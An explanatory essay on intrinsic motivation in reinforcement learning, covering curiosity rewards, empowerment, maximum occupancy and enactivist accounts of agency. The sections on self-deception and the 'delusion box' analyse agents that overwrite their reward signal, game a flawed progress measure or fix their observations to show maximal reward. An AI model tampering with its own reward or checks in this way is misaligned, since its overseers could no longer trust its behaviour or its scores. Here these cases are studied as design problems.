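Learning progress is hard to measure when a program takes in millions of pixels, so some researchers went back to rewarding prediction error and tried to exclude errors caused by noise. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained a network to look at the scene before and after an action and guess what the action had been. The network learned to ignore details that didn't help it guess, such as leaves blowing in the wind. The program was then rewarded only for errors in predicting the features the network had kept. With no reward from the game, it learned to get through about a third of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*.

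A year later Yuri Burda, Pathak and others trained curious programs in 54 games and simulated worlds, again without any reward from the games, and many of the programs played surprisingly well. The team also set a trap by putting a television on the wall of a maze and giving the program an action that switched it to a random picture. Pathak's filter did not screen out the pictures, because the program's own action changed them. With the television there, programs took far longer to learn the way to the end of the maze, although some eventually did. Researchers now call any source of endless, useless surprise a "noisy television".

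A common alternative is to reward information gain, meaning how much an observation reduces the program's uncertainty about the world. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* explains that this reward can also trap a program. Each throw of a fair die gives about 2.6 bits of information, because it settles which of six equally likely results has come up. The program could therefore throw dice all day for the reward, learning each result but nothing more about dice. Rewarding improvements in the world model avoids this, because the model's predictions about the die can't improve once it gives each side a one-in-six chance.

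According to the article, probably no change to the reward can remove such traps completely. People who love video games eventually stop because they need to eat, so the article proposes experiments in which programs have a limited supply of energy and must eventually stop too. The article adds that a program with a fixed intrinsic reward can run out of ways to earn it, and may then repeat a few old activities indefinitely. To prevent this, the surroundings would have to keep producing new challenges, for instance through competitors that also learn.

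Other researchers use errors in predicting reward instead of errors in predicting pictures. Gershman describes a design from 2020 with two learners. One explores and is rewarded for the size of its reward prediction errors, whether the reward is higher or lower than predicted. The other learns from the first learner's experience how to earn the ordinary reward.

This reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a slot machine pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. The best prediction is 0.5, so every play gives an error of +0.5 or −0.5, and a program rewarded for the size of the error alone will play forever. If good surprises count as positive and bad ones as negative, they average out to zero and the program has no incentive to keep playing. Gershman prefers this version, partly because a program that seeks bad surprises as well as good ones may spend a lot of time in unpleasant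 places.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Gershman proposes an agent that sets its own goals. At any moment it has one goal, a particular state such as the end of a maze. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 everywhere else, and it learns to get there by ordinary reinforcement learning. A higher-level process chooses the next goal. Gershman calls the quantity this process maximises a subjective function, because it depends on the agent's own condition as well as its surroundings.

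If the higher-level process simply chose the goal with the highest value, the agent would pick the nearest achievable goal again and again. Gershman has it choose the goal with the highest expected prediction error instead. The prediction error δ is the same quantity that dopamine neurons seem to signal, and the agent adds up all the errors it can expect on the way to the goal:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t\right] = V - \hat{V}$$

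*V* is the true value of the goal from where the agent stands, given how it now behaves, and *V̂* is the agent's estimate of that value. The sum comes out so simply because nearly everything in it cancels. Its first two terms are

$$(r_0 + \gamma \hat{V}_1 - \hat{V}_0) + \gamma\,(r_1 + \gamma \hat{V}_2 - \hat{V}_1)$$

The first bracket adds γ*V̂*₁ and the second subtracts it. Every later estimate cancels in the same way, so only the rewards and the first estimate remain. The discounted rewards add up to *V*, and subtracting the first estimate gives *V* − *V̂*. This works only if the estimates stay fixed while the agent adds up the errors.

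In this example, the goal is two steps away, γ is 0.9 and the agent can collect the reward once. If the agent walks straight to the goal, the true value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The table gives the agent's estimates and errors at the start, halfway and at the goal.

| Stage of learning | Estimates | Prediction errors | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 |
| Partway | 0.4, 0.6, 1 | 0.14, 0.3, 0 | 0.41 |
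| After | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In each row the sum equals 0.81 minus the first estimate. The goal is worth 0.81 to the higher-level process before learning and nothing afterward, although reaching it still gives the same reward. An unfamiliar goal three steps away would be worth 0.73, so the agent would go there instead. A goal that the agent cannot reach has a true value of 0 and offers no good surprises. The agent therefore prefers goals that it can reach but has not yet learned to expect.

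An agent that never valued anything it had mastered would have trouble feeding itself, so Gershman also considers a mixture of value and expected prediction error, αV + (1 − α)U, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2, a mastered goal one step away is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. An unfamiliar goal 17 steps away is worth 0.167, so the agent would repeat the mastered one. How far the agent will go to learn something new depends on α.

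A practical difficulty is that the agent doesn't know *V*. If it did, it would have no reason to keep a worse estimate. So it needs another way to predict where good surprises are likely, perhaps from experience that its estimates for unfamiliar goals usually start too low. Gershman says the higher-level process has to make such predictions, but he hasn't yet turned the theory into a working algorithm.

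Gershman cites evidence from psychology. In one gambling experiment, people's recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy they said they were. People also tend to prefer payments that rise over time to payments that fall, even when the rising ones add up to less. In another experiment, children had to fetch a pencil from a wall. When adults just told them to get one, most took a pencil within easy reach. When adults suggested making a game of it, the children tended to choose one they had to jump for. Gershman thinks jumping appeals to children because it teaches them what they can do. They may also just like jumping, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

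### Five criteria and the problem of self-deception

Gershman sets out five criteria for a good subjective function:

- It should lead the agent to a wide range of goals and not round a small loop.
- It should widen that range efficiently, by favouring goals that the agent can achieve now and dropping them soon afterwards.
- It should reuse calculations that the agent makes anyway.
- It should be hard for the agent to satisfy by deceiving itself.
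- It should not depend on awkward choices about what counts as part of the agent's state, such as whether to include hunger.

Expected prediction error meets the first two because mastered goals lose their appeal, and the third because an agent that learns values already calculates prediction errors. Gershman says it also meets the fifth but doesn't argue for this separately. The fourth is the hardest.

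An agent that chooses its own rewards could decide to find every state rewarding. Gershman suggests that natural selection weeds out animals that do this, because an animal that found falling off cliffs rewarding would soon die. A program needs some other safeguard. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ at 0.9, the total value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that maximised value would prefer this to any single goal, but one that maximised expected prediction error would soon come to expect the 10, and its prediction error would fall to zero.

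Until its estimates caught up, however, that difference would be as high as 10, about twelve times the value of the goal two steps away. Under this rule, the agent could still deceive itself, but only temporarily.

The agent could also keep its estimates low, so that every success came as a surprise. Gershman replies that an agent that slowed its learning would get less value, because it needs to learn to reach its goals. This is a good answer if the same learning improves both the agent's skill and its estimates. But an agent that could erase its estimates and keep its skill would avoid this loss.

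### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had proposed a more general test of self-deception in 2011, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to change anything the agent observes, including its reward signal. They asked what various ideal agents with unlimited computing power would do with the box.

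An agent that seeks reward would set the box to show the highest possible reward and leave it there. Events in the outside world would then matter to it only if they threatened the box. An agent that seeks knowledge might try the box to find out how it works, but would have no lasting use for it. It can't learn anything new about the world from observations it has programmed itself, and while it looks at them it misses what it could learn elsewhere.

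This is a strong argument for rewarding knowledge, but it depends partly on the unlimited computing power. A real program can't always foresee what its own programs will produce, so it could have the box generate an endless series of number puzzles and make learning progress by solving them. Schmidhuber welcomes this possibility and counts finding laws in self-made number sequences as a mathematical discovery. A program that worked only on such puzzles would really be learning, but it would learn nothing about the world outside the box.

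A program might also tamper with the measurement of its progress. The robot that alternated between hitting walls and standing still had, in effect, earned reward by exploiting a badly designed measure. Schmidhuber's theory guards against this by testing the old and new world models on the same data, ideally everything the program has ever observed. The program also gains no net reward by forgetting something and relearning it. If it erased what it had learned about the pattern on the first screen, its error would rise from 0.2 back to 0.5. It would lose 0.3 in reward, and could only earn the same 0.3 back by learning the pattern again.

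These safeguards assume that the program can't change the result of the test. If one of its actions could overwrite the reward signal, ordinary reinforcement learning would train it to use that action, as it trained Metoyer's agents to reset their needs. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it evaluates what it would learn, but a program trained on a numerical measure of learning may come to pursue a high score instead of learning.

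### Whether growth is the goal

A reward for learning progress is more closely tied to growth than any reward in Singh's experiments. If progress is measured accurately, the program can't receive the reward unless its knowledge increases. It could still receive the reward without exploring, for example if an engineer installed a better world model.

A program rewarded for learning does not necessarily pursue knowledge. Schmidhuber describes its goal as finding or creating data that it can model better than before, and treats reinforcement learning as only the means. But he also gives the example of a world where red boxes contain patterns the program can learn and blue boxes contain noise. He remarks that the program only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. A program that had learned only this would be pursuing red boxes, just as Singh's agents pursued half-open ones.

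One way to find out is to move the patterns into the blue boxes while the program watches. If it pursued knowledge and understood the change, it would switch to blue boxes at once, whereas a program that pursued red boxes would keep opening them until the reward stopped.

The robot on the play mat comes closer to pursuing knowledge, because it chooses between kinds of activity by comparing how much progress it estimates each one offers. But it looks only one step ahead, as Schmidhuber objects, so it would choose a little progress now over much more a few steps later, like the agent that shook the puzzle box for a crumb. A program that planned further ahead would wait for the larger gain. If such a program also looked for knowledge wherever it expected to find it, and gave up other rewards for it, there would be little reason to deny that growth in knowledge was its final goal.

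Gershman's agent, by contrast, needs no idea of growth while its goal is to reach the end of a maze. Growth comes from the rule that picks its next goal. This rule favours outcomes that are better than the agent predicted, which is not the same as favouring knowledge. Suppose the agent believes that the way to a goal is open and values the goal at 0.81, when in fact the way is blocked. The true value is 0, so the expected prediction error is −0.81. The rule therefore discourages the agent from going to look, although it would learn something important if it did.

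Gershman regards this as a strength of the theory, because people sometimes behave the same way. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate the danger and avoid the genetic test. But animals also seek information they can't use. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons preferred an option that gave them food only half as often as the alternative, as long as coloured lights signalled early whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the pigeons' estimates were too low, so they could expect good news. The theory can explain both results, but researchers would have to measure the estimates independently to test it.

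On Gershman's account, the agent has one goal after another, under a rule that favours growth in skill. But the rule also gives the agent a reason to avoid finding out that it has been too optimistic.

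## An agent rewarded for keeping its options open

A system can also grow by becoming able to do more. A child who learns to walk can reach new things, even if she may have learned very little about them. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a way to measure this ability, and other researchers have since used the measure as a reward. These designs reward the agent for having many options. An agent could also seek options as a means to something else, because they are useful for almost any goal.

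### Counting options

Empowerment is the amount of influence that an agent's actions could have on what it later observes. The definition treats the actions as a message that the agent sends through the world to its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that the agent could get through:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)}\,\big[H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)\big]$$

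Here *s* is the present state, *A* is an action or a sequence of actions, and *S′* is the state that results. *H* is entropy, which measures in bits how hard something is to predict. If four results are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, and if the result is certain, it is 0. The first term is large when many different states could follow. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that remains once the action is known. The maximum is taken over all possible ways of choosing actions, *p(a)*, including ones the agent never uses.

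When chance plays no role, the second term is 0 and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows. Suppose an agent on a grid has to move one cell at every step and can't move into walls.

| Position | Cells it can reach in one move | Empowerment | Cells it can reach in two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a large room | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.2 bits |
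| Middle of a long corridor | 2 | 1 bit | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Dead end of the corridor | 1 | 0 bits | 2 | 1 bit |

At the dead end the agent can only turn back, so it has no choice if it looks one move ahead. If it looks two moves ahead, it can choose between continuing away from the dead end and returning to it. Looking further ahead measures the agent's options better but takes far more computation. With four moves to choose from, there are over a million sequences of ten moves, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that the exact calculation soon becomes infeasible.

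Now suppose the floor of the room is so slippery that every move takes the agent in a random direction. It can still end up in any of four cells, but knowing its action no longer helps predict which one. The second term is 2 bits and the agent's empowerment is 0. Random dots on a screen would be worthless to this agent for the same reason.

### A balanced pole and an evolved sensor

*Keep Your Options Open* (2008), by the same three researchers, observes that sugar gives more options to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee, and money to a person. The researchers suggest that empowerment could guide an animal wherever evolution has not yet given it a more specific drive.

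They tried this on a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. At each step the agent could push the cart left or right. It calculated how much its next ten pushes could affect the pole's angle, and chose the push that led to the higher empowerment. The agent balanced the pole upright, although nobody had given it that task. While the pole is upright, the agent can still tip it either way. Once the pole leans too far, it will fall whatever the agent does, and empowerment drops to 0.

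But the researchers had chosen the pole's angle as what the agent would observe. Empowerment measures only the influence an agent can perceive, so the choice of sensors helps determine what the agent does.

The team also used empowerment to improve the agent's sensors. An evolutionary search arranged up to 20 detectors around an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre. Each arrangement was scored by the agent's empowerment over four steps, minus a small penalty for each detector. Near the source, the best detectors formed a cluster that measured the agent's position. At 12 cells away, they formed an arc that showed only the direction of the source. The agents' abilities grew over the generations because the search was designed to increase them, but no agent was pursuing that growth.

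Knowledge can increase empowerment too. In another experiment, a robot dog tilted its head up and down while a sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front. The effect of a tilt depended on whether a book stood there, so knowing about the book raised the robot's empowerment. An agent rewarded for empowerment may therefore have a reason to learn, as a way to gain control.

### A reward for variety

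An agent can have many options without using them. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a reward for using them. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that an agent's goal is to follow as wide a variety of paths through actions and states as it can in the long run. The value of a state *s* under a policy π is

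$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

The first entropy is high when the agent chooses unpredictably among many actions, and the second is high when an action's result is unpredictable. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ discounts the future as usual. In most of the simulations β is 0, so only the variety of actions counts. Empowerment subtracts unpredictability in the results, whereas a positive β adds it.

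The agent avoids death even though the formula has no term for survival, because a dead agent has only one "action", staying where it is, so its entropy is 0 forever. Suppose a living agent normally has two safe actions, and that α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9. Choosing between the actions with equal probability gives 1 bit of entropy per step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 bits.

When this agent is at the edge of a cliff, one of its two actions is fatal. If it chooses at random, it gets 1 bit of variety now and a 50% chance of a future worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 bits, for an expected total of 5.5 bits. If it always steps back, it gets no variety now but keeps all 9 bits. The best policy is to step back 512 times out of 513.

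Food matters for a similar reason. Each step in the simulations uses energy, and an agent with no energy can't move. A hungry agent gives up some variety by heading straight for food, because it gains much more variety later.

### Mice, carts and a pet

In one simulation, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put agents in an arena of four rooms with a little food in each. When the occupancy agent had plenty of energy, it wandered through all four rooms. When its energy was low, it went to the food with almost no variation. A second agent, which was rewarded for eating and made enough random moves to live about as long, spent most of its time near one food source. A third agent, which moved only at random, soon starved.

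In another simulation, the agent was a mouse that had a safe home and a single source of food, and was chased by a cat. The mouse often teased the cat and led it around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. An agent rewarded for each step it stayed alive used the same trick but went clockwise 90 per cent of the time. When the mouse rewarded for keeping its options open was close to starving, it risked being caught to reach the food.

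The contrast was clearest with the cart and pole. The simulation ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge of its track. The agent rewarded for staying alive kept the pole nearly upright, as did an agent that maximised empowerment. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side. A simulated four-legged robot using the same principle learned to walk and sometimes jumped or spun.

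These agents' survival is weaker evidence for the principle than the variety of their behavior. Any agent that gets a positive reward for every step it survives has a reason to stay alive, including the one that kept going clockwise. The researchers also decided what counted as death. If the cart had kept all its available actions after the pole fell, the occupancy agent would have had no reason to hold the pole up. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, accept that these terminal states serve the same purpose as an explicit preference for survival in other theories.

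Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also describe a basic form of altruism. An agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined a pet, which moved at random. With β at 0, the fence was open about half the time. With β at 1, the agent left it open nearly all the time, even though this meant using the lever less. The pet's position was part of the state, so letting it roam made the future less predictable, and the agent was rewarded for that. The agent would have earned the same reward from a ball rolling at random, so the result doesn't show concern for the pet.

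Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tested agents that were uncertain where to find food. Two sources lay in opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid, and an agent had to visit a source to find out whether it held food. The occupancy agent roamed between them while its energy was above 15 out of 30, and headed for food when it was lower. The empowerment agent stayed near one source. But it planned only five steps ahead, too few to take the other source into account, and the researchers judged that planning ten steps ahead would take too much computation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an empowerment agent that planned further ahead would also stay near one source.

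### Food as a means, activity as the end

In the experiments by Singh and his colleagues, opening boxes became rewarding because it led to food. Under the maximum occupancy principle, food instead becomes valuable because it lets the agent stay active. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) calls this an inversion of the traditional view that curiosity evolved to serve reward.

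*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review of these theories, applies the reversal to animals. It describes thirst as a temporary drive that keeps an animal able to keep acting. It cites rats that preferred exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food, and zebrafish that kept moving even though every place was about equally rewarding.

This evidence fits the theory, but an animal with separate rewards for eating and exploring would also leave its cage once it had eaten enough. The reversal also fits Barto's evolutionary account, in which variety could be an animal's final goal because animals that sought it left more descendants.

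The review calls a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's own policy. With β at 0, the occupancy reward for an action is the surprise of choosing it:

$$r = -\log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

The agent gets 2 bits of reward for an action it chooses a quarter of the time, 1 bit for one it chooses half the time, and nothing for one it always chooses. An experimenter can't give this reward to an idle agent, because it depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Of the rewards discussed so far, none comes closer to making the activity itself the reward. However, it rewards variety in general rather than any particular activity. A pianist with only this reward would do at least as well by hitting random keys as by playing a sonata.

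The review suggests that the dopamine pulses in Markowitz's mice might reflect this kind of surprise, with unlikely movements being more rewarding. This idea is close to the action prediction error that Markowitz and his colleagues considered, except that in the review's version the animal values the surprise.

The review also counts empowerment as intrinsic, but this doesn't fit its definition well. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out, empowerment depends on the state, the surroundings and the available actions, but not on the policy. An experimenter could carry the agent from the dead end to the middle of the room, and its empowerment would rise from 0 to 2 bits even though the agent had done nothing. Only the approximations that programs compute from their actual behaviour depend on the policy.

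### The goal that sets the other goals

An animal may be thirsty, hungry and tired at once, and something has to determine which need it deals with first. If a higher goal does this, something must set that goal too, and so on without end. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* calls this the "homungoalus" problem, a pun on the homunculus, an imaginary little man in the head whose decisions would need another little man to explain them.

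The review proposes a single permanent objective, which temporary goals such as quenching thirst or walking to the well serve. It concludes that this objective is intrinsic motivation, such as the drive to occupy as many paths as possible.

The regress shows at most that some goal is not set by a further goal. An agent whose only objective was to eat as much as possible would end the regress equally well, because it would drink, rest and explore only as far as this helped it to eat. The review also objects that such an objective would make behaviour repetitive, and that nobody has worked out exactly which rewards animals would be maximising. These objections may be good, but they don't depend on the regress. The review names survival as another possible objective.

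The argument also doesn't show that there is only one such goal. Each of an animal's pursuits could lead to a final goal without all of them leading to the same one. The animal could also choose between its goals by following a fixed rule that isn't itself a goal, such as always dealing with its most urgent need.

The name of the problem comes from *The affective gradient hypothesis*, in which Shenhav uses the problem to argue for a different conclusion. In Shenhav's theory, people imagine possible futures and how each would feel, and act to reach the ones that would feel better. Someone writing a grant application keeps going while the thought of missing the deadline is vivid, and stops for lunch when hunger becomes more pressing. Many such feelings can influence a person at once, so the theory doesn't need a fixed ranking of goals. Shenhav doubts that such a ranking exists, because people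 put up with hunger and pain for social goals.

A supporter of the single objective could ask why hunger feels bad in the first place. Natural selection is a reasonable answer, but it is an equally reasonable answer to why an animal seeks variety. Both answers explain what caused the animal's goals, not what those goals are. Asking why hunger feels bad therefore gives no reason to prefer variety to feelings as an explanation of the animal's goals.

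David Abel's framework describes agents by their empowerment, which is how much control they have, and their plasticity, which is how far the world can influence them. Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026), a report on a talk, notes that this framework leaves open where motivated behaviour comes from. Any agent's empowerment can be measured, even if the agent never tries to increase it.

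### Toys, notebooks and empty messages

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* lists several ways an agent can earn a high empowerment reward without doing anything interesting. The simplest is "camping on a toy". A switch with 16 settings gives 4 bits, twice as much as the middle of the room in the grid example, so the agent could earn a high reward by playing with the switch all day.

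A notebook suits such an agent even better, since every mark leaves a lasting record of a choice. An agent that writes 100 random symbols from an alphabet of eight has recorded 300 bits, but they mean nothing. Two agents can get a similar result by exchanging messages. If one sends random words and the other gives a fixed reply to each, the sender has a large and predictable effect on what it observes, but neither has told the other anything. Where actions can vary in strength, an agent may also learn to use ever larger forces, because a wider range lets it produce more distinguishable results. Designers can prevent this by limiting the range.

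Looking only one step ahead causes the opposite problem, because the agent can miss control it has. Suppose a machine takes two presses, each on one of two buttons, and lights a lamp if the presses differ. An agent that considers each press separately finds that neither has a predictable effect, so its empowerment seems to be 0. If it considers both together, it can decide whether the lamp lights, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

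The limited energy supply that the article proposes could draw the agent away from its toy. If its movements became weaker or less reliable as its energy ran low, its empowerment would fall until it found food. Other agents could also disturb it or compete for the toy, but they might settle into separate territories, each with its own toy.

Seeking variety can also trap an agent. With β above 0, the agent in the four rooms was drawn to a room where every move had a random result. More far-sighted agents spent less time there, because they couldn't rely on reaching food from it. The 2026 review describes a gambler at a roulette table with a vast number of possible bets. Each bet is a different action, so an agent that seeks variety might never leave.

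### Rewarding a level or a rate

Empowerment rewards an agent for its current level of control, so an agent in the middle of the room receives 2 bits at every step for as long as it stays, even though its abilities aren't changing. A reward for learning progress stops once there is nothing left to learn, because it depends on the rate of learning. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore has no reason to grow further once it has reached the highest level its body and surroundings allow.

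Rewarding increases in empowerment would not solve this. The agent would earn 1 bit for going from the corridor into the room and lose 1 bit for going back, so it would still have no reason to leave unless it expected to find more than 2 bits elsewhere. If losses didn't count, it could keep earning reward forever by walking in and out. Learning progress avoids this problem because a program keeps what it learned about one pattern when it turns to another.

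An empowerment agent does have reasons to grow until it reaches the maximum. A new skill, a better sensor or a tool may give it more options, and in a rich world it might go on finding such things for a long time. But growth is only a means to a high level of control. An agent that already controlled a large room would not swap it for a small one where its options would keep increasing but never match those of the large room.

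The occupancy agent's reward also depends on a level, in this case how varied its behaviour is. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues worked out the cart's full policy before it started to move, using complete knowledge of how the cart and pole behave. The cart learns nothing and gains no abilities as it dances, yet its reward for dancing does not decline.

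## A living cell that produces itself

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugar without anyone defining a reward for it, whereas a simulated mouse or cart does nothing purposeful until someone does. The cell moves by spinning the long filaments on its surface. When they turn one way, it swims fairly straight, and when some of them reverse, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. The cell compares how much sugar it detects now with how much it detected a few seconds ago. If the amount is rising, it tumbles less often, so on average it drifts towards the source.

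Unlike a reward prediction error, which it slightly resembles, this comparison doesn't change how the bacterium behaves on later occasions. It affects only when the cell will next tumble, and the rule for tumbling stays the same however often the cell finds sugar. The cell also has no idea of a destination. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) point out in *Defining Agency* that it registers only an intensity that changes over time, and that only the person at the microscope has a map of the sugar.

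The bacterium, then, has no goal in the everyday sense of something that an agent represents and pursues. Enactivists are biologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists who trace the mind back to the self-maintenance of living things. They think the bacterium has a goal in another sense.

### A network that makes its own boundary

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, or self-production, for what they took to be the defining feature of life. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own working parts, including a boundary that holds them together. In a bacterium, enzymes turn sugar and other nutrients into energy and building material, which the cell uses to make more enzymes and repair its membrane. Without the membrane, the enzymes would drift apart and the reactions would stop. A car factory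 is not autopoietic, because it makes cars and relies on other factories for its machines.

Unlike a stone, which goes on existing if nothing disturbs it, a cell has to keep working to exist. Barandiaran and his colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1968 that for metabolism "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". The cell's reward is its continued existence, which is hard to separate from the work of producing itself. An experimenter can put a cell in sugar but can't do that work for it.

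Varela later argued, with Andreas Weber, that self-production is enough to make things matter to an organism. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, replied that it is not, because self-production is all or nothing. Suppose a cell needs at least 10 units of sugar to keep its chemistry going. One cell has 50 units, and another has 12 and is losing one a minute. Both are producing themselves, so by that standard they are doing equally well, and the second has no reason to act before its sugar falls below 10.

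Di Paolo therefore added a requirement that he called adaptivity. An adaptive system responds differently to changes that bring it closer to the limit of what it can survive than to changes that take it further away, and it counteracts the dangerous ones. A cell that starts searching for sugar at 12 units because its stock is falling is adaptive. A cell that carries on unchanged until its stock reaches 9 is autopoietic while it survives, but not adaptive. Adaptivity allows a living cell's situation to be better or worse, because the cell can be nearer to the limit or further from it.

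Not all of *E. coli*'s swimming clearly passes this test. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that the bacteria swim towards some chemicals they can't use, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. Their receptors detect the molecule whether or not it benefits the cell. For some bacteria and some chemicals, however, the state of the cell's metabolism does influence the swimming, and Barandiaran and colleagues use this kind of bacterium as their example. They leave open how to classify a reflex that helps an organism but works independently of the rest of it.

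### Three conditions for agency

Most definitions of an agent take for granted what they are supposed to explain. A well-known textbook of artificial intelligence, for instance, counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which leaves "perceives" and "acts" undefined. Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions instead:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line.
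- Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what happens to it.
- Normativity: the system acts according to a norm that its own organisation generates, so its actions can succeed or fail by that norm.

Asymmetry is the hardest of these to pin down. It can't mean that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Measuring which side has more statistical influence doesn't help much either. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in nearly the same way, apart from a split second at the edge. The three researchers' solution is that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it interacts with its environment:

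$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

*S* is the agent's state, *E* is the environment's state, and *Q* stands for all the conditions on their interaction. The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetrical, since each affects the other. In the equation on the right, the agent alone changes some of the conditions, *p*, during a period *T*. The diver does this by jumping, which replaces firm ground with free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, so the test isn't fully objective.

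They apply the conditions to the person, kitten and bacterium in this table. The verdicts on the thermostat and the program follow from the same definitions.

| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No: the tremor serves no norm of the person's |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No: the mother does the warming | Yes: the kitten needs the warmth to live |
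| Bacterium steered by its metabolism | Yes: it makes its own parts and membrane | Yes: it drives its own movement | Yes: the swimming helps to keep it alive |
| Thermostat | No: people decide what belongs to it | In part: it switches the heating | No: someone else sets the temperature |
| Reinforcement learning program | No: engineers decide where it begins and ends | In part: it chooses actions | No: a designer writes the reward function |

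Strictly, the thermostat and the program can't meet the asymmetry condition even in part, because there is no individual for the activity to come from. The more important difference is in the last column. If a room drops to 5 degrees, the people in it suffer, but the thermostat is not harmed. A program that scores zero for a million steps runs just as well as one that wins every game. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone else has fixed.

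Their definition doesn't require an agent to be alive. An agent needs only a network of processes in which each depends on another, enables another and would run down without the others, and it must act in ways that help keep the network going. They suggest that habits or patterns of brain activity might form such networks, and they don't rule out artificial ones.

### Keeping steady or seeking a maximum

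On this definition an agent's norms come from what it needs in order to go on existing. Growth would then be valuable to a cell only so far as it helped with that. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, show how far an animal could get with maintenance as its only aim. They give each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, an ideal level or setpoint *h\**, and define the animal's drive as its distance from all the setpoints together:

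$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i} |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

The numbers *m* and *n* determine how steeply the drive rises as the body gets further from its setpoints. The reward for any event is the amount by which it reduces the drive. With a single need, *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the square of the gap. If the setpoint is 10 and a meal adds 2, the same meal can be worth very different amounts:

| Level before the meal | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
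|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The body computes this reward, but the reward is still extrinsic, because an experimenter can feed an animal that has done nothing.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close to the setpoints as it can, provided that it discounts the future. Over an unlimited future, the sum of rewards rearranges to

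$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The starting drive is fixed, so an animal can collect more reward only by having less drive along the way. Suppose an animal at its setpoint of 10 starves until its level is 4 and then recovers completely. It loses 36 units of reward and later regains them. Without discounting, the total is zero, the same as if it had never gone hungry. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and one step between the two events, the total is −36 + 32.4 = −3.6, so the animal does better to stay at its setpoint.

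Such an animal can also learn to act before anything goes wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response because doing so reduced its total deviation from the setpoint.

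The simulated agent learns only as a means of keeping its body at its setpoints. Once it has reached them all and can stay there, the best possible future brings no further reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent that has found water still has to explore for food, and suggest adding a reward for curiosity to encourage this. They also mention setpoints that change. If a young animal's ideal weight rose with age, gaining weight would be rewarding, but the animal would be following a schedule and would stop growing when it ended.

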